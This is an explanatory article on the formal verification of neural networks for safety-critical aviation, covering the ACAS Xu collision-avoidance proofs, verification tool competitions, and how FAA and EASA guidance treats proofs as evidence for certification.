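# Formal verification of neural networks in safety-critical industry and standards

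## What does it mean to verify a neural network formally, and how does that differ from certifying it?

Formal verification means using mathematical analysis, rather than tests on samples, to prove that a system satisfies a stated property. For a neural network, a property is a precise statement about the network's outputs for every input in a defined set. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a network steering a drone never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left, regardless of either aircraft's speed. Tests can make this plausible, but a proof establishes it, at least for the network as a mathematical object.

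Formal verification of neural networks gained credibility in 2017, when researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. An authority must approve any system before it flies commercially, so the practical question is whether the people who approve safety-critical systems require a proof, accept one as evidence, or rely on something else. This question is harder to answer because researchers, aviation authorities and EU law use "certification", or a similar word, to mean different things.

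### The verification question and its three outcomes

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes a feed-forward network as a chain of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds offsets called biases, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, after which the network is a fixed function f.

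For example, a network might have one input x and two ReLU neurons. The first neuron computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, x − 1), and the output is the first minus the second. At x = 0.5 the neurons give 0.5 and 0, so the output is 0.5. At x = 2 they give 2 and 1, so the output is 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x.

The general verification question is whether the output f(x) lies in a set Y for every input x in a set X. Let X be the interval from 0 to 2, and let Y be all numbers up to 1.5. The property holds, and a good tool returns a proof. If Y went only up to 0.9, the property would fail, and the tool could return x = 1 as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once.

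The tool can also stop without an answer. A fast method bounds each neuron separately. For x between 0 and 2, the first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 2. That range is correct but too wide, because the method ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. It includes values above 1.5 that the network never produces, so the result is inconclusive even though the property is true.

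The tool can then cut X into pieces and bound the output on each one. Between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always 0, so the output is at most 1. Between 1 and 1.5, the first neuron is at most 1.5 and the second is at least 0, so the output is at most 1.5. Between 1.5 and 2, the first is at most 2 and the second is at least 0.5, so the output is again at most 1.5. The three pieces cover X, so together these bounds prove the property. Researchers call this method branch and bound, and the strongest current tools use elaborate versions of it.

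The number of pieces makes verification hard. Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Tools can rule out most combinations in bulk, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that runs research groups' tools on the same problems. One benchmark started from 60,000 questions about image classifiers. The tool that went on to win the contest had 1,000 seconds for each question and ran out of time on 2,994 of them. On the network where it did worst, out of six, it left one question in seven unresolved.

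### Sound tools and complete tools

Liu and colleagues call a tool sound if a property holds whenever the tool reports that it does. They call a tool complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that doesn't exist. The bounding method above is sound but incomplete. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead counts a false counterexample as a failure of soundness rather than completeness. Both definitions of soundness rule out the dangerous error, which is reporting that a property holds when it doesn't, whereas an "unknown" answer only wastes time.

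In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define a tool as complete if it confirms every true property. They point out that a tool that searches for bad inputs and reports "holds" whenever it finds none is complete by this definition, since a true property has no bad inputs to find. The tool is also unsound, because its search may miss a bad input. The same is true of a test campaign if passing it is taken to mean that the property holds for all inputs.

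A verification method can be sound in theory while the software that implements it gives wrong answers. The VNN-COMP competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An unfinished newcomer had 955 such results, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and the winner had one, compared with 3,164 problems it solved. The best tools are reliable by the standards of research software, but whether a proof can support a safety argument still depends on which program produced it.

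A proof may also not hold for the network as it runs in the aircraft. Most proofs treat the network as a function over the real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, while in double precision it gives 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on particular hardware, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the problem. They designed those networks to exploit rounding, and in a network built in good faith the discrepancies would normally be tiny. But even a tiny discrepancy can move an output out of Y if the output is close to the edge, and a proof about the real-valued function does not rule this out.

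### Local robustness, global properties and testing

Most published proofs concern local robustness, which means that the output stays the same, or within a set tolerance, for all small changes to one input. For a picture x₀ with a given label, X is the set of all pictures in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε, and Y is the set of outputs in which that label still scores highest. One network in the 2026 competition report classified 83.54% of the test pictures correctly. Its "certified accuracy", the share of pictures that it classified correctly and for which the tool also proved robustness at ε = 2/255, was 66.04%.

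A proof of local robustness covers infinitely many images, but all of them are near-copies of one existing image. It also assumes that image's label is correct, so a network can be proven robust even if it gives the same wrong answer for all of them.

A global property must hold over the whole range of valid inputs or a large region of it. For the competition, Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed networks that estimate a mechanical component's remaining working life. Some of the properties are local, such as robustness around a sampled set of sensor readings. Others state that the estimate must lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges, which is closer to what an engineer would call a requirement.

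Global properties are easiest to write when each input is a physical quantity with a known range, and harder to write for camera images. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by an aerospace research consortium whose project included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), raises the question of what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Nobody can define the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian, so there is no input set X over which to prove a property.

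In *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, Katz (2018) points out the problem with relying on tests, which is that they cover a finite set of inputs, while a proof covers all of them but takes much more computation. But a proof covers only the property that somebody thought to specify. Testing can reveal a fault that nobody had imagined, and it can exercise the real program on the real computer, including its rounding.

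### Three things called certification

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee of robustness, usually for one network, one input and one ε. A tool produces it, and no authority is involved. In machine-learning papers, a "certified" network is normally one with such a guarantee.

Certification in aviation is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the applicable safety rules. The product is an aircraft, an engine, a propeller or a piece of equipment, and any neural network inside it is one component among many. A robustness certificate for the network could be part of the evidence for that finding, but not the finding itself.

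Conformity assessment is the procedure under EU law for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on the market. The EU AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, and in many cases the provider carries it out without an outside body. A network could therefore have thousands of robustness certificates without having passed a conformity assessment or received official approval, and it could be officially approved without having a robustness certificate.

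### How authorities approve conventional avionics software

Approval starts with engineers giving each function an assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no safety effect. The level sets how much evidence the component needs, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the software. According to the AVSI report, the safety assessment treats software qualitatively, on the assumption that a sufficiently rigorous process leaves no design error serious enough to matter.

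For software, that process is DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA, with an identical European edition called ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular still in force, describes it as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. A means of compliance is a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a requirement is met. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). A company may propose another method, but it must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it.

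*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how the standard works. Developers refine system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They record the links at every step, so anyone can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, or a line of code back to the reason it exists. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. Level D requires evidence only for the high-level requirements, while level C and above also require it for the low-level ones.

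The next step is to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised. Level C requires every statement to run. Level B adds every outcome of every decision. Level A adds the stricter modified condition/decision coverage, under which tests must show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. Code that no test has reached points to a missing test, an incomplete requirement, or a function that nobody asked for. Together, traceability and coverage support the claims that the software does what the requirements demand and that it does nothing else.

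### Why the method fails for networks

Both supports fail when the software is a neural network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, observe that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

Suppose a programmer writes the two-neuron network with one shared routine for max(0, x), which checks whether a number is positive. A single test at x = 0.5 runs every statement and takes the program's only decision both ways, because the first neuron receives 0.5 and the second receives −0.5. Since that decision has a single condition, the test also meets the level A criterion. Yet it doesn't show what the network does at x = 2, and coverage could still have been complete if training had given the second neuron an absurd weight.

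Line coverage works for hand-written code because different behaviours tend to be in different lines. In a neural network, all the behaviours share the same few lines and differ in the numbers. Luettig and colleagues cite studies in which counting neurons instead of lines did not give the same coverage of behaviour.

Traceability is lost for a related reason. In the small example, all the weights and biases together determine whether the output stays below 1.5, so no single one implements that requirement. A person can still work out why the requirement holds with two neurons, but the AVSI report concludes that tracing the weights back to the requirements may be impossible in a network with hundreds. Without that tracing, the usual argument that the software contains no unintended function fails. Luettig and colleagues suggest that the training data serves as the low-level requirements, but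 concede that a gap remains between those requirements and what the trained network does.

A proof could fill part of that gap. It doesn't depend on tracing weights to requirements, because it applies to the network's function as a whole. It can rule out unintended behaviour across an entire region of inputs, but only the kinds that someone has specified.

### The precedent of DO-333

Aviation authorities already have a way to accept mathematical proofs about ordinary software. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, known as DO-333, adapts the objectives of DO-178C for developers who use formal methods. It is dated 13 December 2011, the same day as DO-178C, and the FAA's circular recognises it. Under DO-333, formal verification may replace certain forms of testing, as Moy and colleagues describe in *Testing or Formal Verification*. NASA notes that a company previously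 had to justify formal methods as an alternative method, but can now earn certification credit for them without doing so.

NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* illustrate the evidence by applying theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system. The credit can extend to the compiled program that runs on the aircraft, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), an explanatory paper without official force. However, Military Embedded Systems reports that a developer who replaces unit tests with proofs must meet additional objectives, and that Airbus and Dassault Aviation have done so by combining formal verification with reviews.

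This precedent is limited. DO-333 permits proofs but does not require them, and the FAA's circular bars its use as a stand-alone document. A developer who proves a property of a neural network must therefore still satisfy the rest of DO-178C, including its provisions on low-level requirements, which a trained network doesn't have. Under the companion standard DO-330, a verification tool that replaces or reduces a required activity must also be qualified unless somebody checks its output. The error counts from VNN-COMP suggest that tools would not qualify easily. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately, which would ease the problem.

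DO-333 shows that regulators do not object in principle to proof as evidence. For neural networks, the AVSI project members said only that techniques like Reluplex might one day form the basis of new certification guidance. They used ACAS Xu as their main example, with the main reservation that its networks were very small.

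## What did the verification of the ACAS Xu networks prove?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, designed to replace TCAS, the warning system that every large airliner must carry. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes measurements of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises its own aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn.

### From lookup tables to 45 networks

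*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists seven inputs to ACAS Xu: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the own aircraft's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system chooses among five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed, "weak left" and "weak right" mean turning at 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" mean turning at 3 degrees per second. Each advisory gets a score, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

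The designers computed the scores in advance and stored them in tables. There are five tables, one per previous advisory, and each covers nearly 90 million situations, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* by Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026). In flight, the computer rounds its measurements to the nearest stored situation and looks up the scores. The tables need more than 2 GB of memory. Recent flight management computers have 512 MB, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a German Aerospace Center study by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026).

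To save memory, researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate the tables, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, or about 13,000 weights and biases. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB.

The 2017 proofs concern early prototype networks, which were proposed as a replacement for the tables in the real system. EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) is the industry standard that describes the ACAS Xu algorithms, and Boniol and colleagues describe the certified tables as the logic used in operation. It is less clear how widely aircraft use these tables, since Christensen and colleagues write that ACAS X cannot run on current avionics hardware.

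### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It represents each neuron by two variables, its value before the ReLU and its value after. The relations between variables are then all linear equations, except the rule that a neuron's second value equals max(0, its first value).

The tool then negates the property. To prove that an output never reaches some value, it searches for an input that makes the output reach that value. If no such input exists, the property holds.

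Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two neurons. The first neuron receives p = x and passes on P = max(0, p). The second receives q = −x and passes on Q = max(0, q). The output is y = P + Q, which equals x for any x from 0 upwards. Suppose somebody claims that y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for a solution with x between 0 and 1 and y between 0.5 and 1, starting with every variable at zero:

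| Step | x | p | P | q | Q | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not P + Q |
| Raise P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | P is not max(0, p) |
| Raise p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q is not −x |
| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

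The input x = 0.5 is therefore a counterexample. Ordinary simplex lets variables violate their bounds temporarily. Reluplex also lets a neuron's two values be temporarily inconsistent, as P and p are in the third row, and repairs them later.

Repairs don't always settle the question, because repairing one neuron can keep breaking the other. Suppose x can lie between −1 and 1, and the claim is that y stays below 1.5. This is true because the network computes the absolute value of x. If repairs don't prove the claim, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. If p is at least 0, the second neuron is off and y = x. If p is at most 0, the first neuron is off and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the claim holds.

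Splitting on every neuron in a 300-neuron network would be infeasible. Katz and colleagues set the tool to split on a neuron only after repairing it five times. They found that after splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, the tool could often determine from the bounds whether each of the others was on or off.

### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They did this by turning any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network. 3-SAT, one of the standard hard problems of computer science, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. They built the network by combining pieces such as a logical "or", which needs only a single ReLU. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

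A method that could verify every ReLU network quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do. But this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. People have to find out by experiment how far verification scales in practice.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with at most 20 hidden neurons, and general-purpose solvers did badly on the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues tested five of these solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. The best solver completed three, while Reluplex completed all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

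They then checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the 45. Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. The running times they list add up to about ten days. Six of the ten properties show the range of results:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
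| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 proofs | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 proof | 50 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 timeout | Not listed |
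| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 counterexample | 11 hours |

All but one of the counterexamples reflected a flaw in the property being tested rather than in the networks. The property failed 35 times because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, which Katz and colleagues judged acceptable. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement between a network and the tables. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

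The proofs also cover less than their descriptions suggest. The property about an approaching intruder applies only at distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, too late for any turn to help. Proving the property is a reasonable sanity check, but it is little evidence that the network avoids collisions. The property about strong turns covered its network's whole input range, but the check timed out.

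Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five points on one network, with five sizes of perturbation. Three of the points were robust even to the largest perturbation, 0.1. The other two had counterexamples at 0.05 but not at 0.025. Proof time rose steeply with perturbation size. For one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness over all inputs at once, which requires comparing two copies of the network, but succeeded only on small networks.

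### Do the networks match the tables?

A network can satisfy properties like these and still differ from the tables it is meant to replace. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed 92% to 99% of the time when the tables give "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time when the tables give a turn. An overall average hides the lower agreement on turns because most situations don't need one.

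Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables themselves, and four failed on at least one table. They conclude that some properties proved for the networks do not hold for the reference system. I give this conclusion little weight because two of the four failed only when the previous advisory was one that the original property didn't cover. The other two concern scores, but the version of the tables the researchers checked keeps only the winning advisory. Still, the paper raises a fair question about whether the tables or the properties define correct behaviour.

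Pairing a network with a small table of its mistakes, a design called a Safety Net, guarantees agreement with the full table at the stored points but not between them. Christensen and colleagues ran networks on every stored point of two simplified systems and recorded each wrong answer in the small table. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% right, and for the simplified horizontal system, the network and its table of mistakes together were almost a thousand times smaller than the full table. They also describe an earlier Safety Net that used Reluplex and other verification tools to cover the regions between stored points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds.

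The networks may not be necessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944 MB table to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB using binary decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns only once, and every advisory stayed the same. For a single intruder, this removes the memory problem that motivated the networks, without any approximation. Their version can't yet handle several intruders at once, because that requires the tables' scores, which it doesn't keep.

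### From a single advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns one response to one set of inputs. Avoiding a collision takes a sequence of advisories, and each advisory changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next inputs. Researchers call the analysis of the whole sequence closed-loop verification.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the original 45 networks prevent collisions. They made the generous assumptions that sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They counted a collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

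They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network, so it had only finitely many possible inputs. They could therefore run the network on each one instead of using a tool like Reluplex. Starting from every possible collision, they worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft out of range of each other.

Bak and Tran usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case the ownship was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back in. They proved the system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded inputs. At 964 feet per second they found a collision in the original system.

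Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. In 150 million simulated encounters, no collision involved an ownship faster than 453 feet per second. Bak and Tran's results show that the system could be unsafe even though the 2017 proofs held. The results don't show whether the tables would have failed in the same encounters, because Bak and Tran tested only the networks.

Sheikhi and Bak later proposed the full encounter as a benchmark in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023), noting that researchers usually study the networks in isolation. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* that approximations like these cannot be certified for aircraft unless exhaustive verification shows they are safe, though this is their view and not a regulator's rule.

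### Rounding errors in the proofs

Reluplex itself rounds its calculations, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower than double-precision arithmetic. After every 5,000 main simplex steps, the tool measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness. The 130 proofs are therefore valid only if rounding errors didn't change the tool's results. Even then, they apply to the network in exact arithmetic, which differs from the one running on an aircraft's computer.

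Ladner and colleagues describe new VNN-COMP rules for 2026, under which the organisers run every counterexample through one fixed program. If the output misses the required range by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result can't count against another tool that reported a proof. The organisers accept that the verdict on such borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

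### A network without a table to copy

The ACAS Xu networks had an unusual advantage, because the tables defined the right answer for millions of situations. *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) uses Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to study a network that had instead learned by trial and error in a simulator. The network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and controlled the aircraft's rate of turn. A team had already flown it in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft.

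The researchers wanted the aircraft to stay at least 2,000 metres apart. Proving this for whole flights was too hard, so they looked at the moment when the aircraft were exactly 2,000 metres apart and checked whether the network could choose a turn that brought them closer. They considered only situations where a better turn was available. Marabou found violations at every intruder angle they tried.

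The researchers also checked six ordinary encounters, such as a head-on approach and an intruder overtaking from behind, and the network did not behave as they expected in five. In a robustness test, a small change to the inputs switched the output from a strong left turn to a right turn. They attribute this to the training, because the simulator probably produced too few of these critical situations. This work makes a stronger case for verification than the ACAS Xu proofs do, because verification found unexpected behaviour in a network that had already flown.

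### What the tools can do now

The ACAS Xu properties are now a routine benchmark. In 2017, successful proofs about the score for a distant, slow intruder took an average of 2.7 hours each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports a run of about a dozen ACAS Xu problems on which the fastest tool took less than three seconds each. In 2026, tools again solved many of these problems in seconds. Some of the speedup since 2017 comes from better hardware.

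The competition also includes much larger networks, such as VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark and can handle transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. It calculates bounds quickly on graphics processors and combines this with branch and bound. For smaller networks, it can also use exact optimisation.

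The difficulty of verifying a network depends on the property being checked as well as the network's size. Properties checked on image classifiers usually concern local robustness, while some ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance and speed. Until 2026, the competition's standard file format couldn't express a property that uses the same network twice, which Katz and colleagues needed for robustness over all inputs. The new format can, and every benchmark in the main track now has a version in it.

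## What evidence do aviation authorities ask for?

A company that wants to use a neural network in an aircraft has to convince an aviation authority, regardless of what verification tools can prove. In Europe, EASA has published a long list of the evidence it expects, most of which is testing and statistics. EASA mentions formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include formal verification, as a possible way to meet a few objectives, but it does not require a proof for any of them.

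### Concept papers and special conditions

EASA sets out its expectations in a series of concept papers. Issue 1, released in December 2021, covers machine learning that assists a human, which EASA calls Level 1. Issue 2, released in March 2024, adds Level 2, in which the system can decide and act under human oversight. These levels describe how much authority the system has and are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

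In Issue 2, EASA describes its objectives as usable but not yet definitive guidance, and warns that following them does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply them to a particular project through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a product with a novel feature that existing rules don't cover. It may also refer to the concept paper in a Certification Review Item, a document that records a certification problem and how the company will resolve it. By May 2023, EASA was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

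The objectives that matter here belong to learning assurance, the planned activities that show a trained model meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. Six of them show where EASA expects tests and where it leaves room for proofs:

| Objective | What the company should do | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give measurable bounds on how well the model generalises | Statistical theory, or a large separate test set |
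| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements | Tests, which EASA recommends |
| LM-12 | Verify the model's stability across its whole operational design domain | Verification cases with disturbances such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases, with formal methods as a "promising" option |
| IMP-06 | Check that preparing the model for the aircraft's computer hasn't harmed its properties | Specific verification methods, for example formal methods |
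| IMP-11 | Verify the model against its requirements after integration | Tests, which EASA calls necessary |

Under IMP-11, EASA expects the company to test the model on the computer that will run it, and again with the surrounding equipment, including the sensors. A proof could add to those tests but not replace them. For conventional software, by contrast, DO-333 lets formal verification replace certain forms of testing.

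### What a generalisation bound promises

LM-04 concerns the gap between a model's error during development and its error in operation. EASA writes E_in for the average error on the training data and E_out for the expected error in operation, so the gap is G = |E_out − E_in|. A generalisation bound has the form:

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the company will tolerate, and δ is the risk it accepts that the training data were unrepresentative by chance. The probability is over all training sets of the same size that the company might have collected.

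EASA gives one classical bound as an example. If N is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

G < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

The number d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of points on which the family's models can, between them, produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The bound tightens as the amount of data grows and loosens as d grows.

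If d is 13,000, roughly the number of weights and biases in one ACAS Xu network, then with a million training examples and δ = 0.001 the bound is about 0.26. A model that was wrong 1% of the time in training could be wrong 27% of the time in operation without violating the bound. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 1.6 billion examples. A real network of that size probably has a larger VC dimension, which would make the bound even looser. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the company has an unreasonable amount of data.

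It therefore allows bounds that come from testing and don't depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows that about 38,000 independent test cases, none of them used in training, are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point at the same confidence. But a network would have to pass about 7 million tests without an error to show that it is wrong less than once in a million cases.

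Even a tight bound applies to average performance over the situations the system is likely to meet, so the network can still perform poorly in rarer ones, such as the turns in ACAS Xu. A proof covers every input in a region, however rare, but does not show how often the network is right outside that region.

### Stability, robustness and local proofs

EASA distinguishes stability from robustness. Stability under LM-12 concerns ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise. The company should check both normal and edge cases. Under a later objective, it should also confirm that these checks covered the whole operational design domain.

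LM-13 concerns robustness in harsher conditions, which for a camera system might include snow and fog. EASA also asks for test inputs from outside the conditions the model was designed for, and for "adversarial" cases, which don't follow from any requirement but might still make the model misbehave.

Under LM-13, EASA calls formal methods "promising" but notes that they appear "limited to local evaluations". This is fair for most work on image classifiers, but too pessimistic for small networks with a few physical inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu.

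Local proofs are hard to extend to a whole domain. Suppose a network has five inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, and a tool can prove robustness within 0.025 of a given point. Covering the domain would take 20 regions along each input, or 3.2 million proofs in total. That might be feasible for a small network, but not for one that takes images with thousands of pixels.

Some of those proofs would also have to fail. A network that chooses between "left" and "right" must switch somewhere, and close to that boundary a tiny change in the input can change the answer. Engineers who want to prove stability everywhere therefore have to specify where switching is acceptable, for example where both turns are safe.

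In a more modest example of formal methods, EASA suggests that an optimisation tool could imitate an attacker by searching for inputs that make the model fail. The developers would add these inputs to the data and retrain the model to make it more robust. The useful result is a counterexample rather than a proof. Retraining changes the weights, so proofs about the old network no longer apply and the developers have to run the tool again.

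### Moving the model onto the aircraft

IMP-06 contains EASA's strongest wording on formal methods. After training, engineers convert the model to a format the aircraft's computer can run. They may also change its arithmetic, for example by using a fixed number of digits. EASA asks the company to list the properties that must still hold after these changes and to verify that they do. It expects "specific verification methods" to be necessary and gives formal methods as an example. Elsewhere in the guidance, EASA mentions a simpler check, which is to run the same test data through the new version and compare the results.

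The two-neuron network from the first section shows how that simpler check could miss a fault. Its output is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which stays at 1 for every x above 1. If the conversion rounds the second neuron's output weight from 1 to 0.99, the output at x = 2 becomes 1.01, which may be within tolerance, but at x = 100 it becomes 1.99. A test set with few large values of x might miss the error, but a tool that bounded the difference between the two versions over the whole range would find it.

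A proof that the trained network was converted faithfully doesn't require anyone to define correct behaviour or specify what a pedestrian looks like, because the trained network serves as the reference. For the same reason, the proof wouldn't reveal faults that the trained network already had.

### The research behind the guidance

Two research projects explored how companies could meet these objectives. In one, ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods using a network that estimates a bearing's remaining life. The project's report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, says formal methods can help assess a model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. This is a wider role than in Issue 2, which doesn't include stability or intended behaviour. However, the report's discussion is theoretical, and it recommends no specific tools.

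A bearing is a good subject because engineers already know some things about it. For example, more wear should never lengthen its estimated life. To check this, a tool has to compare the network's outputs for two sets of readings that differ only in wear.

A life estimator is much harder to verify over wide ranges of many inputs than for small changes around one recorded history. It typically reads several sensors over time, and each reading is a separate input, so ten sensors with 20 readings each give 200 inputs. Splitting each input's range in half just once would produce 2^200 regions to check.

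The other project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked at generalisation, data completeness, and robustness. Its partners included Numalis, a French company that sells formal analysis of AI systems. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* says its purpose is to recommend methods and tools for meeting the requirements on machine-learning components. In Issue 2, EASA said it expected the results to refine the evidence for LM-04 and LM-13.

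Those recommendations have not yet become official instructions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, February 2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them. A company can therefore propose a formal proof, but it has to persuade EASA that the method and the tool are adequate.

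### Proving an error bound region by region

Collins has developed a more ambitious method for networks with few inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and proves a limit on the network's error in each. It suits networks that replace a slower calculation or a large table, because the original calculation or table defines the correct output.

Suppose the correct output is x² for x between 0 and 1, and a crude network returns x instead. The largest error is 0.25, at x = 0.5. A tool that only knows the range of each function over the whole interval sees that both lie between 0 and 1, so it can only prove that the error is at most 1. If it cuts the interval into pieces and compares the ranges on each piece, the proven limit falls:

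| Number of pieces | Proven limit on the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.26 |

The last row covers every value between the points, which a test at 100 points does not. It also shows where the error might be large, so engineers can retrain the network or use the original calculation there.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 pieces per input, two inputs need 10,000 regions, three need a million, and ten need 10^20. The method also needs a trustworthy reference that a tool can bound. When the inputs are few and such a reference exists, the method answers EASA's complaint about local evaluations, because the regions together cover the whole domain.

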